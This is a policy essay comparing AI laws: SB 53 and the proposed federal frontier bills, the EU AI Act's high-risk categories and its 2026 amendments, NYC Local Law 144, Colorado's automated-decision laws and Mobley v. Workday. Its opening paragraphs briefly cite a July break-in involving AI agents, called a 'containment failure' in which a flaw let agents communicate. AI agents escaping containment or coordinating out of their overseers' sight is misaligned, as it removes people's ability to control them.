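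SB 53's duty to have a safety framework depends least on whether a model is on sale. It had been in force for six months by July, but the break-in still happened. One possible gap is the timing of the internal assessment. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe it as due before "extensive" use within the company, and a model under test may not have reached that stage. A more basic problem is that California doesn't check whether the framework is adequate. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators would have had to assess how OpenAI managed risks from internal use, though they could also have missed whatever flaw let the agents communicate.

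The emergency powers in both federal proposals would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in in July, which fell far short of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Mowshowitz cites the incident to argue that these thresholds are too high. Hashim is otherwise very critical of Anthropic's draft, but says it has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act for containment failure, which is roughly what happened in July.

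### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

A spending threshold can miss a small company with an efficient method. If the cost of matching a model falls sixfold a year, as the compute requirement does, matching a $1 billion model would cost about $170 million after one year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but reply that the largest developers will still produce the newest dangers, so rules for those developers remain necessary. They admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models behind the frontier, beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient.

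Spin-offs are easier to deal with. A developer might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion, but banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one. The FRONTIER Act also combines the revenue and spending of affiliates. Its definition of an affiliate needs work, though, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary" and, read literally, might exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A company founded by former employees would rightly count as separate, even if they took much of their knowledge with them.

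Foreign developers are harder to supervise. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which would include a Chinese company that sells to Americans. But an American auditor can't easily inspect an office in Hangzhou, and the company may not publish its research spending. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's 2025 models fell below California's compute threshold, although US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable American ones. The government could exclude an uncooperative company from the American market, as it has excluded new foreign robots, but Americans could still download its open-weight models.

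For open-weight models, rules on the developer's conduct have to take effect before release. The FRONTIER Act would treat releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new risk assessment, and the developer would then have to publish a new report. A draft statute by Ball would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. A person who removed a model's safeguards this way would be responsible for doing so, but most people who do this at home spend far too little to meet a company-size threshold.

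### Advantage to incumbents

Regulation often favours large companies because they can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. Size thresholds reduce this advantage by exempting small competitors. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million in revenue. WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could soon, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. A company of that size can afford an audit, although the fixed costs will take up a larger share of its revenue than of OpenAI's. The federal tiers reduce this disadvantage by imposing the most expensive duty only on companies with ten times the AI spending.

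Large developers may also influence what the rules require. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft put business interests ahead of safety. A weak federal law would spare Anthropic's rivals too, so Anthropic seems to have been protecting itself from the government more than from start-ups. Legislators need technical advice, and much of the expertise is inside the five to ten companies they want to regulate.

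## The EU's list of high-risk uses

The frontier laws apply to a few very large developers. Most people are more likely to encounter AI when an employer screens their job application or a bank decides whether to lend to them. The European Union's AI Act covers frontier models too, but its duties for "high-risk" systems depend mainly on what a system is for.

### How the Act sorts AI

The Act attaches rules to AI in four places:

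- **Banned practices.** Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright, such as social scoring, building face databases by scraping the internet, and reading people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **Listed uses.** Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.
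- **Regulated products.** Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, and the product law requires an outside body to assess it.
- **General-purpose models.** Their developers have separate duties, which increase above the EU's compute threshold.

The Act therefore targets uses in Article 5 and Annex III, machines in Annex I, and capability in the rules on models, and one robot can fall under several of these. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system inferring emotions from someone's face or posture uses biometric data, while one inferring them from the content of typed text does not. A companion robot that watches a resident's face for signs of sadness would therefore normally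 be high-risk, but a chatbot that infers sadness from her typed messages would not be, at least under the entry on emotion recognition. A classroom robot like Sally could teach in the EU, but generally would not be allowed to infer pupils' emotions from their faces.

High-risk systems are legal. The provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. For most listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to supervise the system.

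### A tool that ranks CVs

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads 200 CVs and ranks them for a vacancy. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6* sets out the rules for classifying it, which amount to five steps:

1. **Decide whether it is an AI system.** The tool runs on a language model, so it is. A program that only follows rules written by people, as Robodebt did, might not be.
2. **Check the product laws.** The tool is not part of a toy, a lift or any other regulated product.
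3. **Check the list.** Annex III includes systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates, so the tool is on it.
4. **Look for an exemption.** A listed system is exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or performs a preparatory task.
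5. **Check for profiling.** A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions.

The ranking tool fails at the fourth step. Sorting school applications by the year group applied for is a narrow procedural task, but the Commission's draft excludes systems that score or rank from that category. Having a recruiter make the final decision would not fix this, because human involvement does not change the tool's purpose.

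The tool would also fail at the fifth step because ranking job applicants is profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her likely performance at work.

### The same model summarising CVs

The provider could use the same language model for other tasks, with different results:

| What the model does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
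| Ranks CVs for a vacancy | High-risk | It evaluates candidates |
| Summarises how well each candidate suits the vacancy | High-risk | It evaluates candidates in words |
| Puts each candidate's jobs, dates and degrees under fixed headings | Probably exempt | It reorganises facts without judging them |
| Helps a candidate tailor her own CV | Not on the list | Only the candidate sees the advice |

The draft guidelines do not appear to give an example of CV summaries. They exempt a system that organises information from CVs in a searchable database, but not one that produces "competence profiles" on which shortlisting depends. An ordinary summary could resemble either. A model that reduces a four-page CV to 100 words might omit the illness that explains a two-year gap, and a recruiter may then reject the candidate because of the gap, even though the model did not evaluate the candidate. The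 case for an exemption gets weaker as summaries get shorter and fewer recruiters open the full CV.

The provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between two programs. If one program summarises the CVs and another ranks the summaries, the European Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another.

### Describing a way out

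A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. That stated purpose is a proxy for how people will use the system.

A provider that claims an exemption must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale. According to the draft guidelines, the record should describe the intended purpose, explain why the system is on the list, state which exemption applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

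The Commission proposed dropping this registration duty in November 2025. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that legislators kept the duty but simplified it. They deleted two items from the registration form, including the short summary of the provider's reasons. The public will be able to see which exemption a provider relies on but not its reasons, although authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

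Staying off the list takes less work than claiming an exemption. A company that sells an "assistant for busy offices" and never mentions hiring has no exemption to justify and nothing to register. The Commission tries to prevent this in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything, the intended purpose will include any high-risk use that is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. To exclude a use, the provider must do so clearly in all its materials. Forbidding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a recruiter using the system.

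A provider that does this consistently is outside the high-risk rules, even if some customers use the product for hiring. Rewriting a description is even easier than removing a bayonet mount from a rifle, but a company that wants to sell to recruiters has to tell them what its product does. The gap is therefore much wider for general office software than for specialist hiring tools.

Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But they would first have to notice the system, and a product doesn't appear in the database if its provider considers it unlisted.

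The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not come out until 19 May. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### Who is responsible for an unplanned use

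If a care home manager uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants for a nursing job, who has to meet the provider's duties depends largely on how the chatbot company described its product.

Under the draft guidelines, the chatbot would be high-risk if the company presented it as good for any office task and did not consistently exclude hiring. The company would then have the provider's duties, leaving the care home with only the deployer's.

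If the company did exclude hiring, the care home has changed the chatbot's purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The care home would then have to document and test a system built on a model it cannot inspect.

The original company normally has to help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that this help includes technical documents, warnings about known failures and access for testing. But the company owes none of it if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A care home made responsible by that exclusion may therefore not get the information it needs to comply.

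This arrangement is defensible, because a developer can't prepare for a use it has forbidden, and the rule gives the care home a reason to buy a proper hiring tool instead. The tool's maker would be in a stronger position than the care home, because any company supplying it with a general-purpose model must agree in writing what information and access it will provide. But many small employers won't know that typing a request into a chatbot could make them a provider. It is also unclear whether a manager who pastes in a single CV has changed the system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

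### How many systems are high-risk, and at what cost

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. The German organisation appliedAI tested this estimate in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It examined 106 systems used in business and classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as not high-risk. It could not tell whether the other 40 percent were high-risk.

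The high-risk share of that sample could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, entirely above the Commission's range. The sample was not representative of all AI, and the Act was still a draft, so the figures do not show that the Commission was wrong about the whole market. The unclear cases are a bigger problem for companies, which may pay lawyers to classify a system that turns out to have no high-risk duties. The 2026 guidelines should settle some of these cases, but it is still unclear whether an ordinary CV summary counts as high-risk.

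The Commission also estimated in 2021 that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. According to a study prepared for the Commission, a company without a quality management system might also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large manufacturer probably has one already, but a start-up with a single hiring product might spend more on the management system than on the product.

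These are all forecasts, because the high-risk duties have not started. In 2026 legislators accepted that the burden was heavier than expected. They blamed delays to the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and to the national bodies that are supposed to supervise those companies.

### The postponement

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the start of duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

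A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A CV-ranking tool launched in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2030 without having met the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

Like the American gunmakers of 1994, AI companies have an incentive to launch products before the deadline. Customers expect software to improve, which should limit this effect. But the exemption also gives providers a reason to delay major redesigns, including ones that would make their tools fairer.

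### The ban on nudification apps

The same law added a prohibition to Article 5. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The best-known targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban also covers the older systems that are exempt from the high-risk duties.

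The ban came late. An app called DeepNude attracted worldwide attention in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, but legislators finished the Act in 2024 without banning such apps. Criminal and privacy law already covered some of the conduct. Those laws mostly apply to the person who makes or shares an image, whereas the new ban also covers the company that supplies the tool.

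Once legislators wanted a ban, they acted fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the ban applied just over a year later. One member quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban". But legislators were lucky that a suitable bill was already under discussion, because the Commission reviews Article 5 every year but cannot add to it without new legislation.

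Annex III is easier to update. The Commission can add a high-risk use through a delegated act, unless Parliament or the national governments object. But the new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission would struggle, for example, to fit companion chatbots that encourage emotional dependence into any of these areas. A list of uses can therefore be extended fairly easily to a new kind of hiring software, but covering a harm that its drafters did not foresee may require new legislation.

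The ban's wording is better than its timing. It covers providers of systems whose purpose is to make the prohibited images. It also covers providers of general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without major technical changes, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. So a company can't avoid the ban by calling its app a photo editor. For users, the ban depends on their purpose, so an illustrator who makes lawful pictures with a poorly protected generator does not break it.

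This test considers both what a system can do and what its provider has done to prevent misuse. It would close much of the gap for office assistants that employers use for hiring, but it would be harder to apply to them. A filter can look for nudity in an image, but a chatbot company would have to distinguish a manager ranking job applicants from a student practising for a business course.

The ban has exceptions for consent and for some medical uses, and it excludes cartoonish images. It will be hardest to enforce for open-weight models, because their developers cannot recall them. Under the amending law, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the model was released. The ban is too new for there to be evidence on whether these apps have become harder to find.

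### Robots under the Machinery Regulation

Most robots are not on the list of high-risk uses, but their safety systems can be high-risk under the product laws. One example in the draft guidelines is a vision system that detects a person near an industrial robot and slows or stops it. A system can also be high-risk if its failure would be dangerous, whatever its purpose. Software that makes a gas heater burn more efficiently is high-risk if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, while software that recommends songs in a toy is not.

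In the 2026 amendments, legislators removed most of the AI Act's direct duties from machinery, because the EU already had a new law for it. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers a robot whether it has legs, wheels or a fixed base. Several of its requirements address machines that learn or act autonomously:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space.
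- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond appropriately to people and tell its operators what it is going to do.
- The manufacturer must protect safety functions against tampering, including through a network connection.
- The design must limit dangerous contact with people and the psychological stress of working beside the machine.

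If a safety function relies on machine learning that changes its own behaviour, an independent body must assess it. The manufacturer of the care-home robot would need such an assessment if the robot used this kind of learning to detect when its grip might hurt someone. A fixed force limit would not trigger this requirement. The rule therefore encourages manufacturers to use simple, predictable safety systems, as its drafters probably intended.

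The regulation contains little about bad advice or emotional dependence. The Commission must add some of the AI Act's other protections, such as requirements on data quality and human oversight, to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, an inspector can check whether the care robot might crush a resident's hand, but will have fewer rules to apply to the data used to train it.

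The regulation also excludes many household appliances. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi usually falls instead under the EU's radio equipment rules, which let the manufacturer assess its safety without an outside body. It may be hard to say whether a humanoid that does housework is a household appliance. If it is, the same machine could face stricter checks when sold to a care home than when sold to a family looking after an elderly parent.

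## Laws on automated hiring and other major decisions in New York City and Colorado

The EU's duties for hiring tools do not start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how employers respond to them. New York City has enforced a law on such tools since July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have checked whether employers follow it. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 that also covered decisions about loans, housing and health care, but replaced it with a weaker one before the original took effect.

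### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

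The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 men (25 percent) and 60 of 300 women (20 percent). The impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

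The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it would risk a discrimination lawsuit. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

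### Which tools the law covers

The law covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces a person's discretionary decision. The city's final rule limits this to an employer that does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's score, ranking or other simple output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment

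Suppose a hospital chooses nurses by combining a tool's CV score with an interview score. The hospital needs an audit if the CV score counts for 60 percent, but not if the two scores count equally, even though the CV score may still determine who gets the job.

### The study of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, as an applicant would, for the two documents the law requires employers to post. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, less than 5 percent in both cases.

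These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might be violating the law, but it might also not use a hiring tool, or it might have concluded that its recruiters give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. Employers make this judgment themselves and do not have to publish it, so an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

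The students searched within months of enforcement starting, so some employers may just have been slow. But more time would not solve the main problem, because an employer that considers itself outside the law has no reason to post anything.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but they are poor evidence about hiring tools in general. Most tools may treat the groups similarly, or employers that received bad results may have published nothing after reducing the weight they gave the tool or deciding that the law did not apply.

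### The state audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies.

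The auditors found only potential violations, since they faced some of the same uncertainty as the students. Still, they found 17 where the department found one, which suggests that the department was missing problems a more careful reviewer could see. According to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that ignored both duties was therefore harder to catch than one that posted a flawed audit.

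The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More inspections should catch employers that rely heavily on a tool and ignore the law, but the city would have to change the law's definition to cover the tools it excludes. New York State could have gone further, but Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a state bill on high-risk AI, including hiring tools, among those that failed.

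### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, was modelled partly on the EU's. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the law regulated AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions", such as those on jobs, housing, loans and medical care.

Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give their customers information about a system's risks and limits. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, tell people about its use, and let them correct their data and appeal. The attorney general would have enforced these requirements.

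Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but asked the legislature to revise it. In his signing statement, he objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of whether anyone intended to discriminate. American employment law had for decades prohibited some practices that disadvantage a protected group without any intent, which weakens his objection. The law's new requirements were the paperwork and the duty on developers.

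Small companies had stronger grounds to object. The law excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and impact assessments if they did not train the system on their own data. It had no similar exemption for small developers, so a start-up with ten employees would have had the same documentation duties as a large software company. More generally, critics said the law would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

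Legislators could not agree on a revision in 2025, so they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Pressure from outside the state then grew. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that President Trump named the Colorado law in a December 2025 order against state AI rules, that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, and that the federal government joined the suit. A working group published a new framework in March 2026. The replacement bill, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May and passed on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later, so the 2024 law never took effect.

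### What the present law requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It still covers consequential decisions in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services, but it exempts most health-care providers and their contractors from the main duties, except when they make employment decisions. A hospital would have to tell a rejected nurse about a hiring algorithm, but would usually have to give patients only a general notice that it uses such technology.

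The legislature dropped the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. What remains is mostly a duty to inform people:

- **Before the decision,** the deployer must give clear notice that it uses automated technology. A prominent public notice is enough.
- **Within 30 days of an adverse decision,** it must explain in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played.
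- **On request,** it must explain how to correct inaccurate data and offer "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable.

The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software. But the phrase "commercially reasonable" could excuse companies from many reviews. A company that rejects 20,000 applicants a year may argue that it cannot afford to have someone reconsider each of them.

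Developers must still tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, training data and known limits. The exemption for small deployers is gone, as Alston & Bird note, but so are the duties it covered. A shop with five employees that uses a hiring tool will have the same notice duties as a national chain.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company that can fix a violation generally gets 60 days to do so before enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. For the budget year that ends in June 2027, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee. New York City's experience suggests this is far too little to find employers who don't identify themselves.

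### How much influence is enough

Colorado's law applies when the technology "materially influences" a decision. Its output must be more than a minor factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The 2024 law covered outputs that were merely capable of altering the outcome, so the new test is somewhat narrower. It is still much broader than New York City's:

| How an employer uses the software | New York City | Colorado from 2027 |
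|---|---|---|
| Automatically rejects everyone below a certain score | Covered | Covered |
| Gives the score more weight than the interview | Covered | Covered |
| Gives the score and the interview equal weight | Not covered | Covered |
| Lets a recruiter consult the score and choose freely | Not covered | Covered if the score affects the outcome |
| Puts CVs into a standard layout without assessing them | Not covered | Not covered |

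The third row follows an example in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). In the example, an employer gives equal weight to an automated score and the interviewers' scores, and must explain this weighting to a rejected candidate.

The fourth row is the hardest to apply, because only the recruiter knows how much the score affected her. Under the draft rules, the state would presume that the software's ranking influenced a recruiter who saw it and picked someone near the top, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The employer could then try to prove otherwise.

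Business groups want a narrower test. CCIA, a technology trade association, prefers California's rules, which also start to apply on 1 January and cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (*Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking*, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to narrow the presumption and give businesses at least another year to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

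The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A recruiter may read every application, choose the best candidate and only then notice that the software ranked her first. But the employer can check its records and question the recruiter, and the rejected applicant can't, so it is reasonable to make the employer explain. The burden of a mistaken presumption is also modest, since the employer mainly has to send a notice and offer a review.

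The privacy think tank FPF (2026) objects that Colorado's definition does not consider how independently a system works, although an AI agent that takes many steps by itself poses more risk than a prediction that a person properly reviews. This could justify heavier duties on agents, but it is a poor reason to exempt systems with a human reviewer, because the state would then have to find out whether the review was genuine.

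Colorado's definition has another possible gap. It excludes chatbots that nobody has marketed, configured or "intended" for consequential decisions, if their terms of use forbid such decisions. If a manager pastes 50 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chatbot's developer probably has no duties. The employer should still have duties, because the manager clearly intended to use the chatbot for hiring. But the law does not specify whose intention counts, and an employer might argue that only the developer's intention does.

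### Saying that a person decides

In earlier cases, manufacturers usually had to change their products to avoid the rules. Colt removed a bayonet mount and a flash hider, and Nvidia disabled most of a chip's arithmetic capacity. An employer can avoid Local Law 144 by writing in its hiring policy that the software's score never counts for more than the interview, while keeping the same software, scores and recruiters. This costs almost nothing, and applicants would not notice any difference.

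The employer may be sincere. If recruiters start reading applications that the software would have rejected, the law has reduced reliance on the software, much as the drone rules led DJI to make lighter drones. That would not necessarily make hiring fairer, because recruiters have biases too. But the written policy would look the same whether or not recruiters actually read those applications.

An inspector could often tell them apart with the right records. Suppose 200 people apply and a recruiter interviews 20 of them. If she ignored the scores, and the scores had nothing to do with merit, about two of the 20 highest scorers would get an interview. If 19 of them do, the employer will struggle to argue that the scores hardly mattered, though it could still say that the recruiter and the software picked out the same good candidates. The inspector would learn most from checking whether the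 recruiter ever disagreed with the software. A recruiter who never interviews anyone with a low score, however good the CV, is probably relying on it.

Colorado requires deployers to keep for three years the records needed to demonstrate compliance, which may make such comparisons possible. An employer in New York City can avoid the law by giving a person enough of a role in the decision, but in Colorado a person's involvement does not by itself remove the employer's duties. The Colorado employer may also have to provide a further human review afterwards. The EU likewise covers a tool that ranks candidates even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

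### Discrimination law and *Mobley v. Workday*

Some critics argue that AI-specific hiring rules are unnecessary because discrimination law already covers the outcome, whatever tool an employer uses. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an applicant can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The challenge does not depend on how much weight the employer gave the software.

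The main test of this argument is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

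Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions, but in 2024 the judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had delegated part of their screening to its software. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the judge partly wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. If employers could blame the software and its supplier could blame the employers, an applicant might have nobody to sue.

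In May 2025 the judge let the age claim against Workday go forward on behalf of other applicants across the country. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), the judge found that Workday's rankings could amount to hiring recommendations. That reasoning makes it harder to avoid liability just by leaving the final decision to a person.

HR Dive reports that Workday has continued to contest the case, arguing that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way in other cases, but the California court where Mobley sued took the opposite view in 2017. If a higher court sides with Workday, a large part of the case could fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

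In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims, including disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a ruling on the merits. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

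The case partly supports the critics. Mobley's claims don't depend on a definition of AI, and they cover age and disability, which a Local Law 144 audit would not have tested. Discrimination law also gives employers a reason to fix a biased tool, while Local Law 144 requires them only to publish the audit results.

But applicants can sue only after they have been harmed, and they first need some reason to suspect the software. Most rejected applicants never learn that an employer used any. Federal help has also weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement. Applicants can still sue at their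 own expense.

Colorado's law could make such suits easier. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's discrimination law, and divides responsibility by fault. A developer is liable only for uses it intended or advertised, and neither side can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Mobley had to infer that software was involved, partly from an email's timestamp. The August draft rules would require an employer to tell a rejected applicant her score if it was a principal reason for the decision, along with the personal data behind it.
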